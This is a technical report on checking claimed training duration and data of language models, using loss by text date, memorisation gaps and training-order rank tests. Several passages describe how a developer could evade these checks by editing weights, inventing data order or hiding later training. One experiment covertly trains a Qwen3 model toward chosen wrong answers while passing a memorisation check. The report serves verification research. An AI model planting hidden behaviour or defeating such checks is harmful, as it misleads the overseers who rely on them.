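| January 2018 | 12.0 | 0.8 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| January 2019 | 11.2 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| January 2020 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| January 2021 | 11.0 | 0.3 | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| January 2022 | 12.4 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Both models have an effective cutoff of January 2020 and the same relative curve, although the long run's perplexity is about a quarter lower in every month. Cheng and colleagues rescale because raw perplexities are not comparable between unrelated models, which differ in data and training. *When to Review* (2026) points out that the tokenizer matters too. Rescaling makes the dates comparable but discards the level of the loss, where any effect of training duration would mostly appear.

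### Why the effective cutoff is often older than the stated one

The method worked best on models trained only on the Pile. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J all had a noticeable drop in perplexity around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. The Pile includes that copy three times.

More recent models matched their stated dates much less closely. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model predicted versions from mid-2019 best. FalconRW's training data included web text up to February 2023 but excluded every page from Wikipedia's own site. The model's loss was still clearly lowest on Wikipedia versions from around January 2020.

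To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of open training data for copies of their test articles and assigned each copy to the month whose version it matched most closely. They found that Common Crawl's copies of the web contain a lot of old material, so a 2023 copy includes Wikipedia text that dates back to 2016. They also found that the filters meant to remove duplicates miss many of them. FalconRW's data contained two versions of an article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in the numbering of their references, and RedPajama's web data had ten copies of a page about the actor Adam Sandler. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were older than 2023.

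The effective cutoff therefore depends on how many copies of each version the model trained on. The deduplicated Pythia models show this most clearly. They processed as many tokens as the ordinary ones, but the Wikipedia copy no longer counted three times, so their effective cutoff was earlier and their date curve had no sharp minimum.

Small Pythia and LLaMA models had more erratic curves than large ones, but the low point fell at the same date. Results were also stable with as few as 100 test articles per month.

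The team used *New York Times* articles, 500 for each month from January 2016 to July 2020, as a source that grows by adding new documents. The tested models' perplexity rose in early 2020, when the web data in the Pile ended. These articles have no earlier versions, so copies of old versions can't make the estimated date too early.

### A second estimate from verb tense

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, reran the Wikipedia test on five newer models and compared it with a test of their own. They gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and recorded the probabilities of the next word. The past forms are "was" and "were", and the present and future forms are "is", "are" and "will". The estimated year is the first for which the present and future forms are together more probable than the past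 forms. If a model gives the past forms 0.55 and the others 0.40 after "In 2021 there", but 0.44 and 0.50 after "In 2022 there", its year is 2022. (These probabilities are invented.)

The table gives some of their results for base models, which have had no fine-tuning.

| Model | End of training data | Wikipedia version predicted best | Year from verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
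| RedPajama, 7 billion | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | December 2023 | November 2020 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

Over 13 models, the Wikipedia test was wrong by 2.71 years on average and the verb-tense test by 0.85 years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Wikipedia test, which measures which version of one source dominated training rather than the date of the newest text. The date at which its loss is lowest can also be unstable. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model had an effective cutoff 18 months later than the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family, although both had training data up to December 2023.

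A finer version of the verb-tense test, which used a month as well as a year, was off by 9 months on average. More than half of the total error came from the larger OLMo 2 model, for which the test gave January 2029. Van Adrichem and colleagues also scored whole sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2020". The probabilities of both the past and present versions rose as the year approached the end of the training data and then dropped sharply. These results form a curve of loss against date, but from only twelve sentence patterns.

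### Base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2

The developers of OLMo 2 published its training data and checkpoints, so van Adrichem and colleagues could track the estimated year during training. Pretraining had two stages, first on a large general web corpus and then on a smaller, more selective mixture. The verb-tense year of the 1-billion-parameter model was 2021 at the end of the first stage and 2023 at the end of the second. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 2022 to 2024. Within each stage, the year was stable.

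The team then built simple counting models from samples of each stage's data. One counted which verbs followed the phrase "In [year] there", and the year it gave moved from 2020 to 2024. The released models' predictions therefore changed along with the text, which is good evidence that a date test can detect a later phase of pretraining on newer content.

Asking a model for the date is much less reliable. Before fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model's answers to ten prompts eliciting the current year averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After instruction fine-tuning, it answered 2023 to every prompt. The year inferred from verb tense persisted through fine-tuning.

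The researchers also tried to move both years by fine-tuning the smaller model on instructions in which they had shifted every number between 1000 and 9999 by a fixed amount. They tried eight target years from 1988 to 2223, and the year the model named followed the target almost exactly. The verb-tense year reached 2029 for a target of 2029, 2040 for 2041 and 2050 for 2058. For the other five targets, including 2017, it stayed between 2020 and 2022. The researchers count 2017 as a near success, although its estimate of 2020 hardly differs from the estimates for targets that were missed by decades.

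Editing the weights directly was more effective. It moved the verb-tense year to within six years of each of the eight targets, while the year the model named stayed at 2022 or 2023. A developer could therefore fake the result of this test. Changing the loss on thousands of dated documents to match would presumably be harder, so a verifier should compare several kinds of dated text.

### Words from before and after 2020

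A new word is a sharper test than an edited article. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained twelve models with the GPT-2 design, one for each year from 2011 to 2022. Each had 117 million parameters and was trained on 2.5 billion tokens of news and Wikipedia text, none of it published after the model's year.

The team measured the perplexity of "COVID-19" and "coronavirus" without preceding text. Perplexity was very high for the models whose data ended before 2020 and very low for those with later data. All twelve models scored similarly on ordinary benchmarks, so the difference came from the dates of their data.

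In the same study, the researchers trained the 2022 model further on 1 billion tokens from each of the older datasets. The resulting models still had much lower perplexity on the pandemic words than models that had never trained on later text. The result was similar for the names of 310 national leaders. Further training on text from two years before a leader took office raised the perplexity of the leader's name, but not to the level of a model trained only on text from that time. A short final phase on old text therefore did not hide the earlier training on newer text, at least in models of this size.

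### Further training on newer text

More often, developers train a model further on new text to bring it up to date, which can change its loss on old text as well as new text. *TiC-LM* (2025) trained models on 114 months of Common Crawl, one month after another. When the training used only new text, the models lost much of their performance on older months, and preserving it required mixing old text back in. In *When to Review*, ordinary continued pretraining of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model nearly tripled its perplexity on facts from Wikipedia, including facts that had not changed. A method that returned to old material at intervals kept the increase to roughly 30%.

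For released models, the evidence of a second phase is mostly indirect. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and used an algorithm to find the dates at which scores dropped. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 out of 2 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and then updated it with a more limited set of newer text.

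In their full results, Moonshot's Kimi K2, two Mistral models and Google's largest Gemma 3 model also have their first drop in the last week of February 2023. This is a reason for doubt, because four developers are unlikely to have ended a training phase within a week of one another. Something about the questions, or the amount of web text about events after that date, more likely caused the shared drop.

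Less text also exists about recent events when a developer gathers the data. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested models on successive versions of programming libraries. Scores were lower on newer versions of interfaces that change often, even for models whose cutoff came after every version in the test. The paper attributes this to programmers having written less code with the newer versions by the time of training. A gradual decline in a date curve therefore needn't mark the end of a training phase.

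Question tests have two further weaknesses. Fine-tuned models refuse many questions about recent events, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of those after its last drop. *Test of Time* (2025) also found that rewording questions with a language model, without changing the underlying solutions, could remove the fall in scores after the cutoff. Measuring loss on original documents avoids refusals, because the model only has to assign probabilities to text the verifier supplies.

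### Dates do not count tokens

Low loss on text that could only have been written after a certain date shows that training continued past that date. High loss on such text is weaker evidence that training had stopped by then. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) took models trained on historical text and measured their loss on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Loss began to rise around each model's cutoff, but according to the paper, this doesn't rule out that some later text leaked into the training data.

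If a developer declares that pretraining ended in 2022 but the model predicts 2024 text as well as 2021 text, the developer has left out some training. Loss by text date gives little indication of how much. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trains several released models on a further 6 billion or 40 billion tokens of web text from after their cutoffs. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, originally trained on 4 trillion tokens, the larger update adds only 1% to the training duration. An undeclared phase a hundred times as long could use text from the same months.

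While choosing their settings, Drinkall and colleagues trained three models on 2.5 billion, 5 billion and 10 billion tokens. The data for all three ended in 2020 and came from the same sources in the same proportions. Their average benchmark scores were 48.2%, 48.2% and 46.4%, and most of the final drop came from a test with only 273 questions. Models of this size do barely better than chance on these benchmarks, so the scores couldn't reveal the difference in training duration. Loss on ordinary text might have revealed it, but the study doesn't report that loss for these three models. All three would presumably have had low perplexity on "COVID-19".

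The OLMo 2 checkpoints show the same thing at a much larger scale. The verb-tense year of the 1-billion-parameter model stayed between 2020 and 2022 throughout the first stage of pretraining, which processed most of the model's tokens. An early and a late checkpoint from that stage therefore have about the same date but very different training durations. The twelve yearly models, by contrast, have equal training durations but cutoffs up to eleven years apart.

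The level of a date curve may still be evidence of how long a model was trained, even though its shape isn't. *LibEvoBench* found that three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model, which share a training corpus, had almost identical declines with release date and differed mainly in their overall scores. But the level is the same evidence as the overall loss discussed earlier, which model size and recipe could also explain.

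The date of the test text affects how well a verifier can estimate training duration from loss. For the 70-billion-parameter example in the previous section, 0.01 nats of extra loss changes the estimate by about a fifth, so even a small penalty for unfamiliar dates would matter. Text published after every model's cutoff is certain to be unseen, but it raises loss more for models with older data. The share of recent text in the training mixture has a similar effect. Thomas and colleagues found that models trained on only the last five years of web text usually predicted the next year's text better than models trained on everything up to the same cutoff. Older test text reduces the date penalty, but some of the models may have trained on the same documents.

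## Loss on the training data itself: memorisation and order

A language model usually has a lower loss on text it trained on than on similar text it has never seen. A verifier who happens to score a model on its own training documents will therefore overestimate how well it predicts text in general. But if the developer discloses some of the training data, or the order in which the model processed it, the verifier can use the same effect to check whether the model trained on the disclosed text and, in some cases, whether it did so early or late in the run.

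### The memorisation gap

The memorisation gap is the difference between a model's loss on comparable unseen text and its loss on text from its training data. For a passage d and a set of weights W,

M(d, W) = mean loss of W on unseen text − loss of W on d

If a model has a mean loss of 3.10 nats on unseen web pages and 3.06 nats on the pages its developer disclosed, the average gap is 0.04 nats. A single passage is weak evidence, because some passages are much easier to predict than others whether or not the model has seen them. The verifier therefore averages over thousands of passages.

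The unseen text has to come from the same mixture and the same period as the disclosed text. Otherwise, the date effects described in the previous section could produce a gap in loss even if the model had seen neither set. The best comparison text is a random part of the same corpus that was kept out of training, but the verifier then has to trust the developer to have kept it out.

### How the gap changes during a run

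Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tracked the gap through a whole training run. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, just under one pass through the corpus. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the data into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens, and scored the segments at the checkpoints.

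Each segment's average gap was largest at the checkpoint saved right after the model trained on that segment, then shrank gradually as training continued. The pattern disappeared when the team assigned the same data to segments in a random order instead of the true one. It appeared again in a run with two passes through the data in different random orders.

The team found the same pattern in public Pythia checkpoints, and it was clearer in larger models. In the 70-million-parameter model it became hard to see near the end of the run, when the learning rate was low. In the 1-billion-parameter model it was still clear at the last few checkpoints, and scoring as little as 0.1% of the data was sometimes enough to show it.

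### Checking a declared training record

Choi and colleagues used this pattern to test a training transcript of the kind Shavit had proposed, including the order of the data. Their main quantity is the rise in the gap over one segment:

ΔM(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_(i−1))

W_i is the checkpoint saved after segment i. If the developer trained on passage d in segment i, the rise should usually be larger for d than for passages from elsewhere in the training data.

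To test a declared order, the verifier finds the median rise over a sample of all the training data, then counts how many passages from the declared segment exceed it. If the declared order is false, each passage has an even chance of exceeding the median. If 560 of 1,000 passages do, the declared order passes, because chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in 10,000 trials.

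Another test looks for data that the developer declared but skipped. In an example with invented percentages, the verifier finds the value that 10% of rises on unseen text fall below. Skipped passages would behave like unseen text, so if 2% of the passages in a declared segment fall below that value, at most 2/10, or 20%, of the segment was missing from training. If the developer had skipped half of the segment, about 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6% of its passages would fall below the value, which gives a limit of 60%. In the GPT-2 experiments, which left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, the test consistently separated each case from an honestly declared segment while scoring only 1% of the data. For the smallest Pythia model, the limit was too loose to be useful.

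The gap can also expose a record assembled from two different runs. A developer might declare the first nine checkpoints of one run and then the later checkpoints of another, which had trained on undisclosed data until then. Choi and colleagues simulated this and found that memorisation of earlier declared segments stopped abruptly at the switch. A checkpoint from an honest record would still have a small gap on segments from some time before.

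Scoring 1% of the data with these tests adds only about 1.3% to the compute of the original run. But the tests can't detect text that the developer trained on and left out of the record, because the verifier doesn't have that text to score. One experiment added 50% more web text to a segment and another added 5% GitHub code, and the memorisation test gave the same results as for an honest run. Retraining the segment from the previous checkpoint did reveal the additions, because the resulting weights differed from the declared ones by more than repeated honest runs differ from one another. Even retraining would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments, unless the verifier happened to choose one of them.

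*OVIG* uses the test as a baseline for its own method, which replays parts of a fine-tuning run and compares gradients, the directions in which the weights should change. In its experiment, a provider fine-tunes Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the declared data, but at each step also trains it towards chosen wrong answers, as strongly as each verification method allows without detection. The provider changed 86% of the targeted answers with no check, 86% under the memorisation test and none under *OVIG*'s own check. The memorisation test had nothing to detect because the provider did train on the declared data. The comparison covers only the memorisation signal on ten-step segments of fine-tuning, without the retraining in Choi and colleagues' full protocol.

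### Training order in the finished weights

A verifier with only the finished weights can't see the gap rise and fall between checkpoints. But if the gap fades with time, the final model should have a slightly lower loss on text from late in the run than on text from early on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a test on this difference in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*.

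The test was designed to detect fine-tuned copies of a model, not to verify training compute. One developer, Alice, publishes a model and suspects that Bob's model is a fine-tuned copy of it. Alice knows the order in which her model processed its training data, so she scores Bob's model on a random sample of her training sequences and checks whether it better predicts the ones her model processed later.

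The measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Alice ranks the sequences by the probability that Bob's model gives them, ranks them again by their place in her training order, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two rankings. If the two models are unrelated, ρ should be close to zero. Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so any order was as likely as any other, and an unrelated model can't favour the later sequences except by chance. The distribution of ρ under chance is therefore known, whatever the data contains. For n sequences, the quantity

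t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

follows a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which for large n is practically a normal distribution. From it Alice gets a p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would show a correlation at least that strong.

Kuditipudi and colleagues found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1 when they tested models on their own training data. A correlation of 0.01 means that training order accounts for about a ten-thousandth of the variation between sequences, and it becomes detectable only with many of them:

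| Sequences of 64 tokens | Tokens scored | t for a correlation of 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 640,000 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 6.4 million | 3.2 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000,000 | 64 million | 10.0 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |

Scoring a million such sequences on a model with 6.9 billion parameters took about 75 minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip. For a given number of tokens, the length of the sequences made little difference, but the first tokens of each training example gave the strongest signal.

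A reference model greatly reduces the number of sequences needed. Most of the variation in loss comes from the text itself. A legal disclaimer might have a loss of 0.5 nats and a list of serial numbers 5.0, regardless of when the model saw them. Alice therefore scores the same sequences on a model unrelated to her run and ranks them by the difference between the two log-probabilities. If the reference model has losses of 0.51 and 5.02 on the two texts, the differences are 0.01 and 0.02, which removes most of the variation between the texts.

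The best reference was a model of similar ability trained on nearly the same data in another order. The team used 20 million tokens to test the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the deduplicated Pile. Without a reference model, the p-value was 0.21, which is not significant. It was 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with the ordinary Pythia model of the same size as reference, 0.0012 with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, and 0.0079 with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

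### Tests on 41 fine-tuned models

Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to 41 models derived from published base models, 29 from Pythia and 12 from the OLMo family. Other people had made many of these by instruction fine-tuning, training on human preferences between answers, or averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less for 34 of the 41 models and below 10⁻⁴ for all 12 OLMo derivatives. The deduplicated Pythia models had gone through their data about one and a half times, in a different order each time, so the team tested the whole run and each pass separately, then multiplied the smallest p-value by three to account for running three tests.

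The four Pythia derivatives with p-values above 10⁻⁸ all came from 1.4-billion-parameter base models. One still had a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The other three, at 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64, were not clearly detected. Their loss on pretraining text was between 4.5 and 5.6 nats, compared with about 3 for their base models, so perplexity rose from about 20 to between 90 and 270. Fine-tuning had erased the detectable trace of the training order, but it had also made the models so much worse at predicting ordinary text that a verifier reading a loss profile would notice. Other fine-tuned models of the same size kept a clear trace. These three models came from ordinary fine-tuning, though, and nobody had tried to remove the trace while preserving the model's abilities.

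The test produced no false alarms on the unrelated models. One had the same design and data as a Pythia model but a different random seed, and therefore a different data order. Its p-value against the original model's order was 0.54. The others, OLMo models and Llama 3, all had p-values above 0.1 against the Pythia orders. The test therefore identifies a particular training run, whereas comparing two models' outputs can confuse models that merely share data. By one such measure, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model was more similar to the version trained independently on deduplicated data (0.80) than to one of its own fine-tuned copies (0.77).

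The test also turned up an apparent error in published documentation. Researchers often use the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that its developers describe as trained on the deduplicated Pile. Its predictions match the order of the ordinary Pile instead:

| Model file | p-value for the order of the ordinary Pile | p-value for the order of the deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion parameters, ordinary | 5 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.35 |
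| 2.8 billion, deduplicated, labelled v0 | 0.73 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
| 2.8 billion, deduplicated, main release | 1 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |

This model more likely read 300 billion tokens of a larger corpus once. Going by the label, one would think it had read a corpus of 207 billion tokens about one and a half times. The training duration is the same either way, but a single pass over the larger corpus includes more different tokens.

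A verifier would want to run this kind of check on a developer's declaration, and it worked on a widely used model. It was possible because the Pythia developers published the exact order of both datasets.

### Two findings about Pythia that seem to conflict

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced these models, found that a sequence's place in the training data doesn't affect the chance that the model memorises it. Memorised sequences turned up over the course of training like events in a Poisson process, which occur at random at a steady average rate. Yet Kuditipudi and colleagues could recover the training order from the same family of models.

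Biderman and colleagues sorted sequences into memorised and not memorised and looked at where in the run the memorised ones fell, whereas the rank test uses the exact loss on every sampled sequence, including the great majority that the model could never recite. Suppose the average loss per token varies between sequences with a standard deviation of 0.8 nats (an invented figure), and its correlation with training order is 0.01. The average difference between the first and last sequences of the run is then only about 0.03 nats per token. A difference this small seldom makes the model able to recite a sequence it otherwise couldn't, so the count of memorised sequences would look the same throughout the run. The same difference is easy to detect when averaged over a million sequences.

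Both results can therefore be true, and a verifier should not expect to date a passage by checking whether the model can recite it. The rank test cannot date a single passage either, because the effect is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between texts.

Training order can also show up in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six similar datasets, one after another, and found that the average activations for the six datasets lay along a straight line in the order of training. Differences in loss did not seem to explain the pattern. The experiment covers stages of fine-tuning in a small model, and nobody has shown that the method would work on segments of a long pretraining run.

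### How long the trace lasts

The order of early training remains detectable after much further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether the order of the first pass through the data could be detected in the final 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, which had trained on another 544 billion tokens after that pass. With 64 million tokens of text, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰. For the next version, OLMo 1.7, the final model had trained on another 2,300 billion tokens after the first pass, and the p-value was below 10⁻⁴ with 256 million tokens.

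The formula above gives a rough idea of these traces' strength. If the sequences were 64 tokens long, as in most of the paper's tests, p-values at those two limits correspond to correlations of about 0.006 and 0.002. The second is weaker, as expected after more than four times as much further training. But the two models had different data and training, so a verifier couldn't draw a curve through these figures to estimate the amount of later training.

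Later passes over the training data don't immediately erase the effect of the order used in earlier ones. The team trained a model of about 3 million parameters on 50,000 children's stories ten times over, in a new order each time. Its losses were still correlated with the orders of many earlier passes, generally clearly for the last four or five. However, a stronger signal doesn't always mean a later pass. In the final 6.9-billion-parameter deduplicated Pythia model, the order of the first pass gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷³ and the order of the second gave 1 × 10⁻³⁸. The second pass covered less than half of the corpus, so its sequences differ less in how long ago the model saw them.

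The trace is much fainter in text that a model writes. In one experiment, researchers counted how often runs of up to eight tokens in the text of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model matched each batch of its training data. With 19 million generated tokens, the median p-value was 0.0003 after 100,000 training steps, 0.04 after 110,000, and 0.29 at the end of the run, after 143,000.

A more sensitive method retrains the last part of a run on the same data in a new order and compares how well each version fits the text. The developers of OLMo 2 had published three versions of their models that differ only in the order of the last 50 billion tokens, about 1% of pretraining. A sample of 640 tokens was often enough to tell which version had written it, with a median p-value of 0.006 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The results varied a lot from trial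 to trial because only two other versions were available for comparison. In very small models, the method stopped working after fine-tuning on a number of documents equal to 1% of the pretraining data.

### Whether training continued after the declared end

Suppose a developer declares a run of 1 trillion tokens and discloses the last segment of the training data. If the declaration is true, the memorisation gap should be largest on that segment and smaller on earlier ones. If the developer kept training on other text, the gap on that segment will have shrunk.

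A verifier with reference runs might estimate how much training followed the declared last segment. In an invented example, the reference models have a gap of 0.030 nats on a segment straight after training on it, 0.015 after another 10 billion tokens, 0.006 after 100 billion and 0.003 after 1 trillion. If the unknown model has a gap of 0.006 on its declared last segment, it seems to have trained on about 100 billion more tokens. If sequence losses have a standard deviation of 0.8 nats, a million sequences from the segment and a million unseen ones give the gap a standard error of about 0.001 nats, which is enough to tell 0.006 from 0.030 but barely enough to tell it from 0.003.

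Neither team tested this kind of estimate, and the low learning rate at the end of most runs is an obvious problem for it. Choi and colleagues saw the pattern weaken at that stage in their smallest Pythia model. A model whose training length was reported honestly could therefore have a small gap on its true last segment and look as if it had trained for longer. The reference runs would need the same learning-rate schedule at the end of training, and the same model size because larger models memorise more.

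A tiny p-value in the rank test shows that the weights descend from the declared run, but the p-value was still below 10⁻⁴ for a model that had trained on 2,300 billion further tokens. A developer could therefore add trillions of tokens after the declared end and still pass. To detect later training, the verifier would have to find a weaker correlation than expected, and so would need to know how strong a correlation to expect.

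Undeclared training earlier in the run is harder to find. If a developer mixes undisclosed documents into the declared ones, the declared documents keep their order and the test gives the same result as it would without the additions. If the developer makes several passes over the corpus and discloses the order of only one, the test will still detect that order but will miss the other passes unless the verifier obtains their orders too. A positive result in every declared segment therefore supports a minimum training duration. The test would expose a developer who claimed more training than the model received, but a compute limit gives developers a reason to claim less.

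### What the developer has to disclose

All of this evidence requires training data, and most of it also requires the order in which the model saw that data. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that developers may refuse to disclose this information because of copyright claims or competition, and suggest disclosing only a part, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia documents. That would be enough to test whether one model derives from another, but it would help little in estimating training duration, because the Wikipedia documents could have the same relative order in a run of 1 trillion tokens and in a run of 10 trillion.

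The developer may also have invented the order. The exact p-value is valid only if the order was random and fixed independently of the finished model. Alice has no reason to deceive herself, but a developer under investigation has reason to deceive the verifier. It could score its finished model on a collection of documents, sort them by loss and claim that the model trained on the lowest-loss ones last. The rank correlation would then be very strong, whether or not the model had trained on any of them.

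The training scheme of Choi and colleagues makes this much harder. Before training, the developer computes a hash of the whole dataset, a short code that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. The hash determines the random starting weights and the order of the data, and the last documents in that order stay out of training as the unseen comparison text. The verifier can recompute all of this from the data. A developer who altered the dataset afterwards would get a different order, which would not match the checkpoints.

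The scheme has to be in place before training starts, so it can't help with models that already exist. At present, outsiders can run the order test only on models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers published the training order. Those developers also published the number of training tokens.

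## Fine-tuning experiments: how later training moves the profile

Most people who use language models use fine-tuned ones. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and developers train it further so that it answers questions and follows instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, the model learns to predict example answers that people or other models wrote. Preference training teaches it to favour answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers may also continue pretraining on new documents. The scaling laws and reference checkpoints in the earlier sections describe base models, so a verifier who has only fine-tuned weights needs to know how much this later training changes the loss on ordinary text.

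### The same model before and after tuning

Meta made the Llama 2 chat models by applying supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the base models. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) measured the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter versions on WikiText-103, which is encyclopaedia text. The base model scored 12.66 and the chat model 17.04, so the chat model's average loss was 0.30 nats higher.

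A difference of that size would make an estimate of training duration badly wrong. Under the 2022 scaling-law coefficients, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens has a token term of 0.148 nats. A verifier who measured the chat model's loss and ignored the fine-tuning would calculate a token term of 0.445 nats, which corresponds to 39 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of the true number. These figures are rough because the coefficients come from different text and a different tokenizer.

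The same study fine-tuned both models again with an ordinary prompt format as a control. The base model's perplexity rose only to 12.81, a loss increase of 0.012 nats, but by the same formula even that would make the estimated number of training tokens about a quarter too low. The chat model's perplexity fell from 17.03 to 15.85, and the paper suggests that the extra training undid some of Meta's chat tuning. More tuning therefore doesn't always raise the loss on ordinary text.

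Some fine-tuning does far more damage, as with the three Pythia derivatives in the previous section that had lost the detectable trace of their training order. The increases in per-token loss range from 0.01 nats to more than 2, so a verifier can't apply a standard correction for fine-tuning.

When later training raises the loss, a model looks less trained than it is. This protects honest developers from being falsely accused of understating their training runs, but it also makes real understatement harder to detect. A verifier should ask for the base model if the developer still has it.

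### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the tokens that tuning affects. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 questions, choosing its most probable token at each step. At every position, they gave the base model the same question and partial answer, then recorded where the tuned model's token ranked among the base model's predictions. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 pair, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The results were similar for two other pairs whose tuned models had only supervised fine-tuning.

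Most of the tokens that moved far down the base model's ranking expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot". Factual words usually stayed in first place. The difference between the base and fine-tuned models was greatest at the start of an answer and shrank as the answer went on.

These results are consistent with the rise of 0.30 nats on encyclopaedia text for the same pair of models, because a token can stay ranked first while its probability drops. If tuning lowers the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss on that token rises by 0.59 nats and the ranking doesn't change. If this happened at half of all positions, the average loss would rise by about 0.29 nats. Lin and colleagues also compared the models on answers that the tuned model wrote, which is the text it predicts best. Their figures are good evidence that chat tuning adds little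 factual knowledge, but a verifier can't use them to work out the loss on ordinary documents.

The effect of fine-tuning may also vary with position in ordinary text. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on *New York Times* articles and found that the loss fell most at the beginning of documents. The paper's explanation is that a model without this tuning has to infer the kind of text from the first few words. If so, chat tuning might raise the loss most at the beginning of an ordinary document, because the tuned model gives more probability to conversational text there. A verifier could test this by scoring the opening of each document separately from the rest.

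No published study appears to break down the rise in loss on ordinary text by token frequency or by when in pretraining the model learned the tokens. The best available evidence comes from experiments that measure average loss on whole collections of text, or loss on whole documents.

### Forgetting by steps and parameters changed

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during later training. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, measured how it builds up in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. He fine-tuned the model on either OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers, or 100 news articles published after Llama 2's pretraining. He used LoRA and varied the size of its added matrices to control how many parameters he tuned.

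Kalajdzievski measured forgetting on WikiText-103 as the tuned model's loss on the token that the original model would have predicted, instead of the token that actually came next. This measure F followed a power law:

F = s − c × [(a / P)^α + (b / N)^β]^ρ

P is the number of tuned parameters, N is the number of update steps, and the other letters are positive constants fitted to each dataset. Both fractions shrink as P and N grow, so forgetting rises towards a ceiling, s. The law explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for OpenOrca and 98% for the news articles.

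A simpler rule did almost as well, with forgetting rising in a straight line as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell, however many parameters were tuned. Each drop of 0.1 nats in that loss added about 0.17 nats of forgetting with OpenOrca and 0.11 with the news articles. Kalajdzievski concludes that stopping early or tuning fewer parameters can't prevent forgetting if the model is to learn the new task equally well.

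Each run had 260 steps of 32 sequences, each up to 512 tokens long, for a total of at most 4.3 million tokens. That is about 0.0002% of the tokens in Llama 2's pretraining. So a run far too small to matter for a compute limit can measurably change a model's predictions on encyclopaedia text.

This measure needs the original model's predictions, so a verifier who has only the tuned model can't calculate it. Loss on the actual next token can miss changes that the measure detects. Kalajdzievski tuned the chat model on 6,400 OpenOrca examples and gave it hard multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as the original model to just 67.2% of the questions, because it had lost some correct answers and gained others. Similarly, the average loss for a group of tokens in a loss profile might barely change while the losses on some tokens rise and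 others fall.

### Forgetting by the text used for tuning

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) made the most systematic measurements of loss on pretraining text in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, using about 100 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 12 kinds of text, including code, legal documents and emails. For each kind, they varied the number of available tokens from 300,000 to 30 million and mixed in 0% to 5% pretraining text, a technique called replay. They stopped each run when the model best predicted held-out text of the new kind.

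The loss on pretraining text after this further training followed the formula

L_after = L_before + A × D^β / ((1 + B × r) × P)^α + E

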